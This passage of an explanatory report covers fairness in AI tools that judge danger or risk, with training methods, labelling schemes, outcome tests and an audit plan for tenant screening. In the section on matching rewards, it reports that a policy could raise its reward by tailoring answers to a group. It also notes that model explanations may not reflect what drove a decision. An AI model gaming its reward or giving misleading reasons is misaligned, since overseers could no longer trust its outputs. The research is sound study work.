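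The first round of training also made some explanations more harmful, which Pan and colleagues call *harm drift*. For example, the untrained model wrongly said that a Catholic diocese may not favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, and added a bland remark about qualifications. The trained model correctly said that it may, but added that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. Pan and colleagues compared explanations from before and after training, had the other model write safer versions of those that had become more harmful, and trained Llama again. This reduced the number of harmful changes by 72.6%.

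A tool that judges danger could drift in the same way. It might learn to give an emergency call the right priority but justify that priority with a slur on the suspect's religion, which a dispatcher would then read.

The gains in accuracy may also overstate what the model learned. Wang and colleagues intended their benchmark for testing, not training, and its questions contain clues unrelated to fairness. In the set on harmful phrases, the questions where the model should draw a distinction come from a collection of offensive remarks, while the others come from a collection of mostly harmless sentences about people. A model can learn to recognise which collection a question came from without learning anything about harm. This may partly explain why the trained Llama reached 97% on the normative sets but only 65% on the descriptive ones. But on 280 open-ended questions from outside the benchmark,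 the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

### Matching rewards across a pair

Most people ask language models open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, train models to answer such questions equally well when only an irrelevant group cue changes. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male, and gave each pair one of three labels:

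- *Invariant* (1,737 pairs): the cue should not affect the answer, as with cooking instructions.
- *Dependent* (379 pairs): a correct answer has to use the cue, as when someone asks for notable female film-makers or when sex changes a health or risk assessment.
- *Agnostic* (466 pairs): either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning made unjustified differences larger. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model, called a *reward model*, scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That preference did no damage by itself, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But an answer also scored slightly higher, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15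 for sex, when paired with the prompt it had been written for. The model could therefore score higher by tailoring its answers to the group, even where the group was irrelevant.

Demir and colleagues add a penalty that compares the two versions. Scores under different prompts aren't on the same scale, so they first swap the group words in the answers ("she" becomes "he", for example) and then score both sets of answers under one prompt:

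gap = average score of answers written for this prompt − average score of answers written for the other prompt, with the group words swapped

They calculate a gap for each of the two prompts:

penalty = ½ × (first gap)² + ½ × (second gap)²

Suppose a woman and a man each ask how to negotiate a pay rise. As responses to the woman's prompt, the answers written for her score 6 on average, and the man's answers, reworded for a woman, score 7. The gap is −1. As responses to the man's prompt, his answers average 7.5 and hers, reworded for a man, average 6.3, so the gap is 1.2. The penalty is half the square of each gap, added together, which is 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22. Training pushes her answers towards the quality of his. Making his answers worse would also shrink the gaps, so training keeps the ordinary reward for good answers.

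The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using only invariant pairs. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced the largest gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan, and the lowest accuracy on benchmark questions that call for equal treatment. The new method's answers were of similar general quality, and three language models acting as judges rated them the most consistent between groups. But agreement among the judges was only fair, and no version of the training returned the model to its original low level of bias.

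A simpler alternative, which pushed the model to choose similar words for both groups, did well on multiple-choice tests but worse on open-ended answers. Asked how to reach a savings goal, the model trained this way recommended Black-led institutions and churches to a Black user but not to a white one.

Demir and colleagues then trained on all kinds of prompts except the agnostic ones, and applied the penalty only to the invariant pairs. The model kept its ability to adapt its answers in conversation. The judges' ratings on dependent pairs stayed close to the starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary training. But the model gave fewer correct answers to the multiple-choice benchmark questions that require a distinction than it did under ordinary training, and the gap on yes-or-no decisions like the loan grew as large as before.

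The word swap also limits the method. It can exchange "he" and "she" or "black" and "white", but it can't translate a message into another dialect or find the equivalent of a neighbourhood's name. Dialect and neighbourhood names affected models most in some of the studies described earlier.

### What developers' published rules say

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude not to help a business illegally discriminate against its users because of their protected characteristics.

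OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Uphold fairness" among the spec's rules, along with a rule against hateful content about protected groups. Under the fairness rule, models should apply the same standards to every demographic group by default, with exceptions such as distinctions that the law requires.

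What a ban on illegal discrimination covers varies with local law. A default of equal standards works well for most hiring decisions, but it gives a model little help with a frightened caller whose sex may or may not affect the danger. Someone still has to decide such cases one by one.

### How danger cases could be labelled

The scheme in this part is the author's inference from the law and evidence in the earlier sections, and not a tested method. It keeps the three labels that Demir and colleagues use. Where the law forbids counting a trait, as with race in American hiring, the label is "ignore" whatever the statistics show. In other cases, an annotator would ask five questions:

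1. Does the cue describe something the person did, or only what kind of person they are? Reliable evidence of relevant conduct can normally count.
2. If the cue is a status, such as sex or age, where does the base rate come from? Without a sound source, the model should ignore the cue. Arrest figures that mainly reflect where police patrol are not a sound source.
3. Is there better evidence about this person, or time to get some? If so, the model should use it or ask for it.
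4. How severe are the possible harm and the proposed action? The cue matters only if it moves the risk across the threshold for that action.
5. Would another measure protect people about as well without singling out the group?

The table applies these questions to pairs of cases that differ in one detail.

| Case | Detail that differs | Label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag in a station | He wears Islamic dress, or does not | Ignore | No base rate, and one rule for all abandoned bags would work |
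| Man leaves a bag in a station | He warns a passer-by not to touch it, or does not | Use | Conduct |
| Driver with a clean record and a good road test | Man or woman | Ignore | Better evidence about the individual |
| Applicant for a flat | Home district with many or few arrests | Ignore | Unreliable source for the base rate |
| Van driver, after a job offer | Last seizure a month ago or six years ago | Use | Current medical evidence about the individual |
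| Caller whom a stranger has followed home | Woman or man | Depends on the action | Severity and threshold |

The invented attack rates from the previous section, 3% for women and 1% for men, illustrate the last case. If phoning a caller back is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%, both callers should get a call and the model can ignore their sex. If diverting a patrol car is worthwhile only above 2%, the caller's sex changes the answer. The police could accept that difference, or send a car to both callers and bear the extra cost. If they have not chosen, the accurate label is "agnostic".

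The two cases about the bag show why each story should appear in at least two pairs, one that changes only the group cue and one that changes a relevant fact. A model trained only on the first kind could learn to ignore every detail about the man. Keeping the stories otherwise identical would also make it harder for the model to pass by recognising a style of writing.

Annotators should also record separately whether the risk differs between groups and whether it is permissible to treat them differently. For example, men may crash more often than women, but an employer may still have to ignore an applicant's sex. A model that learns only that the treatment must be the same might start denying that the risk differs, as the models in late 2024 did when prompts asked them to be unbiased.

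### Who chooses the labels

Small groups currently make most of these choices. Wang and colleagues wrote the legal answers and selected the values behind the normative sets, and Pan and colleagues trained on their labels. Demir and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, developed a labelling policy with domain experts and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, apply it to each pair. This is quick, but a model that relies on equal treatment or some other shortcut may pass on that tendency through its labels. The researchers admit that their labels are open to dispute, and they plan to withhold their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting their judgements as the truth.

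The work of labeling danger cases could be divided. Lawyers can say what the law forbids in a given place on a given date, and statisticians can check the base rates. The thresholds are a matter of policy, so a body accountable for the results, such as a police authority, should set them after consulting the people whom mistakes would harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that people should be able to understand and help shape the AI they use. For danger cases, they can do that only if they can see the labels as well as the general rules.

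People will still disagree, and training can hide it. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer that ignores the caller's sex and 40% prefer one that uses it. The usual formula for training a reward model turns this split into a difference in reward:

difference in reward = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A 60–40 split among annotators is a mild preference, but a model that simply maximises its reward will give the majority's answer every time, so its behaviour never reflects the view of the other four in ten. If a different group of annotators had split 40–60, the same process would have produced the opposite rule.

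It helps to ask annotators why they disagree. If one thinks that women who make such calls are attacked more often and another doubts it, the police can check how past calls ended. If they agree on the figures but not on whether sex should count, more data won't settle the disagreement, and a majority vote would train the model on a value judgment as if it were a fact. The developer could instead label the case "agnostic" and leave the choice to the police force that uses the system, as long as the force records its choice and applies it to every caller.

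## Auditing a system that reasons about danger

Correct labels help train a model, but an auditor still has to find out how the finished system treats people. No single check is enough, because each needs different data and misses different problems.

| Check | Data it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Test cases and access to the system | A group cue that changes the output | Whether the change is justified, and any proxy the auditor doesn't vary |
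| Calibration by group | Scores, outcomes and group membership | A score that means different risks for different groups | Crude scores and biased records |
| Decisions at equal risk | Decisions, and enough facts to estimate each person's risk | A stricter standard for one group | Whatever the risk estimates get wrong |
| Outcome tests | Totals for each group | Signs of a stricter standard, without individual records | Many milder cases, and the standard version gives false alarms |
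| Search for a fairer model | Training data and the means to retrain | Disparities the developer could avoid | Bias that all the candidate models share |

### Matched pairs

Testing with matched pairs requires no records of real outcomes, so a developer can do it before anyone uses the system. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. For each applicant, the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

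In 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. It treated the two alike in all other pairs, so its approval rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for white-named applicants. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a difference this large.

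An auditor should report the number of split decisions as well as the gap. If the split decisions had divided 698 to 698, the gap would have been zero, but names would still have changed 1,396 decisions. Some split decisions may also be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by using the models' most predictable setting. An auditor who doesn't use that setting can submit identical pairs and count how often the answers differ. The auditor should also count refusals separately, as Guey and colleagues did in their dispatch audit, because a model might refuse more often for one group.

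None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. A company that replaces its model therefore can't rely on the old audit, even for the direction of the bias.

A matched-pair gap shows that the system used the cue, because nothing else differed, but it doesn't show that using the cue was wrong. In American hiring, the law prohibits using race. But when a model gives a woman followed home higher priority than a man followed home, whether that is wrong depends partly on how often women and men who make such calls are attacked, which the pairs don't measure.

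A gap of zero can also mislead. The haulage firm's hiring aid described earlier never received an applicant's region of origin, but it added risk points for applicants who lived in Eastside, where most southerners lived. If an auditor changed only the region, the score would stay the same and the aid would pass the audit.

Language models can pick up such proxies from writing style. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs for traits such as aggression and intelligence. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard American English. Even without a label naming the dialect, the models generally rated the African American English versions more negatively.

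The auditor should therefore vary likely proxies too, such as dialect and home district. If varying one of them changes the score, the auditor should check whether it predicts danger within each group or only indicates which group a person belongs to.

### Calibration and decisions at equal risk

An auditor with records of outcomes can check whether the same score reflects the same risk in each group. Suppose a landlord's tool gave 1,000 southerners and 1,000 northerners each a 10% risk of falling behind on rent, and 70 of the southerners and 100 of the northerners fell behind. The tool overstates the southerners' risk, so a single cut-off holds them to a stricter standard. This check can't correct for biased records, such as arrest data, and it can't cover the applicants the landlord refused, because there are no outcomes for them.

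The auditor should also compare decisions about people with the same risk. This requires a separate estimate of each person's risk, because using the tool's own score would carry its mistakes into the audit. Suppose the landlord refuses 42 of 100 southerners with a 10% risk and 18 of 100 northerners with the same risk. If the estimates are right, the landlord is applying a double standard, unless the landlord knew something relevant that the auditor didn't, such as a bad reference.

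Adding more facts to the comparison can create the opposite problem. Say 80 of these southerners and 20 of the northerners live in Eastside, and the rest live in Westside. The landlord refuses half of the applicants from Eastside and a tenth of those from Westside, whatever their origin. That produces the 42 refusals of southerners and 18 of northerners. If the auditor compares southerners only with northerners from the same district, the gap disappears, although everyone has the same risk and nothing justifies being stricter with Eastside. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, warn that adjusting for such variables can hide discrimination. An auditor should adjust for risk, not for every fact in the file.

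### The outcome test and its flaw

An auditor often has only totals for each group. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker suggested looking at how often decisions turn out to be right. If police search drivers from two groups and find drugs less often in one group, they may be searching that group on weaker evidence. The share of searches that find something is the *hit rate*, and comparing hit rates between groups is an *outcome test*.

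*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) gave the test a theoretical basis. In its model, unprejudiced police search the drivers most likely to be carrying drugs, and drivers carry drugs less when they expect a search. If one group had a higher hit rate, police would search it more and its members would carry less, until the hit rates were equal. A lasting difference is therefore a sign of prejudice.

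Knowles and colleagues (1999) applied the test to police searches in Maryland, where officers searched Black drivers' cars much more often than white drivers' cars. In the working paper, they report 1,582 searches, with hit rates of 34% for Black drivers and 32% for white drivers. That difference could easily be chance, and they concluded that the figures were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which by the same reasoning suggests that police searched them on weaker evidence, although there were only 97 such searches.

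The conclusion about Black drivers depends heavily on the model. In a reply with the same main title, Dharmapala accounts for the many potential offenders police never see and distinguishes between two levels of offence. Under that model, the Maryland data are equally consistent with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice.

The test has a basic flaw unless we assume that drivers respond in this way. Suppose police search everyone whose risk of carrying drugs is above 10%. Group A contains people with risks of 5% and 50%, and group B contains people with risks of 5% and 20%. Police search only the riskier people in each group, so the hit rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Police appear to discriminate against group B under the outcome test, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

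The mistake comes from using an average to judge a threshold. A double standard affects the people just above or below the cut-off, but the hit rate also depends on how far above it everyone else is. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*.

The flaw can also hide real discrimination. Suppose police now search everyone in group A but still search only those above 10% in group B. If group A is split evenly between its two risk levels, its hit rate falls to 27.5%. That still exceeds group B's 20%, so the test continues to suggest discrimination against group B, even though police apply the lower threshold to group A.

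Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice as well as in theory. They used 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to estimate each group's risks and search thresholds together. Their method avoids the outcome test's flaw, but its estimates depend on assumptions about how risk is distributed within each group.

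### Combining two rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler solution that considers both how often police search each group and how often they find something. Their test indicates discrimination against a group only if police search its members more often and find something less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

The test assumes that as risk rises, one group's share of the people at that level of risk only rises or only falls, so one group is riskier throughout. Suppose police do not use a lower threshold for searching group B than for group A. If B is the less risky group, police will search its members no more often than A's. If B is the riskier group, searches of its members will succeed at least as often as searches of A's. So if police search B more often and those searches succeed less often, police must be using a lower threshold for B.

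For example, suppose that of every 100 people in group A, 50 have a 5% risk, 30 have a 20% risk and 20 have a 50% risk. In group B, the numbers are 70, 20 and 10. If the groups are the same size, B makes up 58% of the people at the lowest risk, 40% of those at the middle risk and 33% of those at the highest, so the assumption holds. The table shows the results the two tests would give under different search rules.

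| Whom police search | Group A: searched, hit rate | Group B: searched, hit rate | Outcome test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 10% in both groups | 50%, 32% | 30%, 30% | Bias against B (wrong) | Inconclusive |
| Also everyone else in B | 50%, 32% | 100%, 12.5% | Bias against B | Bias against B |
| Also a fifth of the low-risk people in B | 50%, 32% | 44%, 22% | Bias against B | Inconclusive (misses it) |

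The combined test avoids the false alarm in the first row, but it misses the milder discrimination in the last row. It is more likely to miss discrimination when the groups' base rates are far apart.

The test can also fail if its assumption is false, as it is in the original example. There, everyone with a 20% risk belongs to group B and everyone with a 50% risk belongs to group A, so B's share rises and then falls to zero as risk increases. If 30% of group B and 10% of group A are above the threshold, police search group B more often and those searches succeed less often, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. An auditor should therefore be careful when danger is much easier to predict in one group than in the other. That difference may also need investigating, as with the bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood.

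Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with estimated risks of loan default, reoffending, carrying contraband and failing the bar exam. It held approximately in all four cases. In simulations based on those estimates, the combined test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was actually favoured.

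They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 Californian police agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people. The Californian records were too incomplete to check the assumption directly, so the result relies partly on the fact that the assumption held for police searches elsewhere.

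For a tenant-screening tool, the warning sign is that the landlord accepts members of one group less often, but those accepted pay more reliably than other tenants. This test can't distinguish dislike from an honest mistake, because a tool that overstates southerners' risk produces the same pattern as a landlord who dislikes them. The test also doesn't measure how large the double standard is.

### Looking for an equally accurate model

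Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 applicants, 80 of whom would fall behind on rent. Model X predicts this from general debts, and model Y from past rent payments. With either model, the landlord refuses 100 people, 60 of them wrongly. Those refused are 70 southerners and 30 northerners under model X, and 55 southerners and 45 northerners under model Y. The landlord therefore gains nothing from the larger disparity in model X.

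To find a model like Y, a developer can train many versions with different variables and settings, discard the less accurate ones, and compare the disparities in the rest. The developer is usually best placed to do this. An American applicant may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but rarely has the data to build one.

The developer should test the chosen version on new data, because the best of 200 versions may have done well partly by luck. If all of them learned from biased arrest records, the most accurate one may simply reproduce those records best. A search that finds no fairer model also doesn't prove that none exists.

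After *Ricci*, it is safer to make this choice before scoring real applicants, so that it doesn't change anyone's result.

### Why the format of a test matters

A language model's score on a public fairness benchmark can depend heavily on how the questions are laid out, yet many companies judge a model's fairness by that score. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats. The formats differed in how they listed the possible answers, for example with letters, numbers or bullets, and in whether the model had to give its answer before or after its reasons. They ran each format five times and averaged the scores.

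Difference awareness changed most for Gemma 2 9B, a small older model, on the affirmative-action questions from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83, where 1 means it drew every warranted distinction correctly. Depending on the format, a buyer could have concluded that the model almost never recognised such distinctions or that it usually did.

Newer models varied less, but still substantially. GPT-5.5's difference awareness ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 on questions about harmful phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.62 to 0.87 on questions about the makeup of occupations. On questions about American discrimination law, both models' scores varied by less than 0.05. So the format may hardly affect scores on one kind of question but greatly affect them on another.

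Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation instead. They had two copies of a model discuss a question, gave one a demographic identity, and recorded how often each copy changed its answer. Some patterns appeared on three benchmarks. But they used only one conversation format, so they have not shown that the new method avoids the problem they found in the old one.

Benchmarks may also measure something other than what their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.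 A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning badly.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject matter did. Weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since "bias" covers many different things. Still, a landlord learns little about a tenant-screening tool from the vendor's BBQ score, which is often the only bias result companies publish for a new model.

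A model can show more bias when it compares people than when it judges them one at a time. When Kondapally and colleagues showed their models versions of a tweet in two dialects side by side, the ratings differed more than when the models saw each version separately. Naming the dialects made the bias worse. Training one model to rate both versions alike reduced the difference for several traits when it saw them separately, but did so less consistently when it saw them side by side. The models are no longer current, but auditors can easily test for the same risk. If a landlord uses a tool to rank five applicants for one flat, the auditor should test it on groups of five rather than one applicant at a time.

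### Testing the reasons a model gives

A model's explanation is another piece of text it produces, and it may have little to do with what determined the decision, as experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggested. If a tool has to write "refuse" before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the refusal.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it rests on. Suppose a tool refuses an applicant "because of two missed rent payments". If the auditor deletes the missed payments, runs the application again and the tool still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. There may have been two good reasons, each sufficient on its own, so the auditor should also remove the other risk factors in the file, alone and in combination. If the tool still refuses with all of them removed, the refusal has some other cause. The auditor should then check whether a northerner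 with the same two missed payments gets the same answer.

A related test keeps the group fixed and varies the evidence of danger. The auditor takes one southerner's application and changes only the number of missed payments, then does the same with a northern version. The table gives invented results.

| Missed payments in the past year | Northerner's estimated risk | Southerner's estimated risk |
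|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 7% |
| 1 | 7% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% |
| 6 | 30% | 30% |

Each column shows that the tool responds to the evidence, and the difference between columns shows how much it relies on the group. When someone has few missed payments, being a southerner raises the tool's risk estimate as much as missing one payment does. That comparison is easier to judge than a gap of three percentage points. Here the group stops mattering once the evidence is strong, but a tool that starts from false beliefs may not behave this way, as Escudé and colleagues found.

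This test also detects a tool that ignores the evidence, such as one that assigns every applicant a 10% risk and so has no matched-pair gap.

### An audit plan for tenant screening

Suppose a letting company wants to screen tenants with a language model. The model reads an application form, a short letter from the applicant and a rental history, and estimates the risk that the applicant will fall three months behind on rent. The company plans to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. The audit plan below is a proposal, its limits are only examples, and a tool that met them could still be unlawful.

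**Sample.** The company randomly selects 2,000 recent applications, removes identifying details and makes an altered copy of each for every cue it wants to test. If a cue changes 5% of decisions, 2,000 pairs give a margin of error of about one percentage point, while 500 pairs would give about two. The company also tests 500 applications close to the cut-off and reports those results separately, because cues affected decisions most in unclear cases in the dispatch audit.

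The company checks outcomes by scoring past tenants using only what it knew when they applied. It selects 1,000 southerners and 1,000 northerners with scores of about 10%. Applicants give their region of origin on a voluntary form that neither the tool nor the letting staff can see. To learn about people it would normally refuse, the company accepts a small random share of applicants just above the cut-off.

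**Comparisons and pass criteria.** The company sets the limits before it sees the results, which are invented here.

| Comparison | Pass if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the name from northern to southern | Gap in refusals is within 2 points, including its margin of error | 0.4 ± 1.0: pass |
| Rewrite the letter in a southern dialect | Same | 3.1 ± 1.0: fail |
| Add missed payments, with the group fixed | Risk rises each time, by similar amounts in both groups | Pass |
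| Use five other prompt formats | Fewer than 5% of decisions change | 3%: pass |
| Calibration at a stated risk of 10% | Each group's observed rate is within 2 points | Northerners 10%, southerners 7%: fail |
| Refusals among people of equal risk, including staff overrides | Gap is within 2 points | 5 points: fail |
| Acceptance and arrears by group | No group has both lower acceptance and lower arrears | Southerners 70% and 4%, northerners 80% and 6%: fail |

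The margin of error also has to fit within the two-point limit. If the company passed any tool whose gap was not statistically significant, it could pass a bad one by testing fewer applications. A gap of less than two points does not permit the company to use an applicant's origin. If the gap reappears in later audits, the company should look for the cause.

The failures suggest that the tool overstates southerners' risk because it treats something about their letters as a sign of risk. A name test alone would have missed this. The company should try a version that doesn't read the letters. If that version identifies as many people who would fall behind, without refusing more people overall, the letters were adding a disparity without adding accuracy. The company should then repeat the whole audit on the new version, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

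**Record of reasons.** For each decision, the company keeps:

- the facts the tool used, with their sources and dates;
- the estimated risk and the cut-off;
- the version of the model and the exact prompt;
- the name of the person who made the final decision, and any reason for overriding the tool;
- the reason the company gave the applicant.

The reason has to be specific enough for the applicant to dispute, such as "your previous landlord reported missed payments in March and April 2026". The manager in Mikhail Arroyo's case saw only "Record(s) Found", which would not be enough. Every three months, an auditor takes 200 refusals, deletes the fact given as the reason for each, and reruns the tool. If the estimated risk doesn't drop for more than 10% of the refusals, the company stops using the tool's explanations until it finds out why.

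**Appeal route.** In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires a landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report to say which company supplied it and that the applicant can dispute mistakes. But that company usually has 30 days to investigate, by which time someone else may have the flat. The letting company therefore gives applicants a chance to respond before it refuses them:

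1. It sends the applicant the proposed reason and the record behind it, and holds the flat for five working days.
2. The applicant can correct or explain the record online, by phone or in person.
3. A member of staff with the power to accept the applicant reviews the evidence before seeing the tool's score.
4. The company answers in writing within three working days and reports any error to whoever supplied the record.

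The company compares how often appeals succeed in each group. It also reviews a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because some people the tool misjudges will not have the time or confidence to complain.
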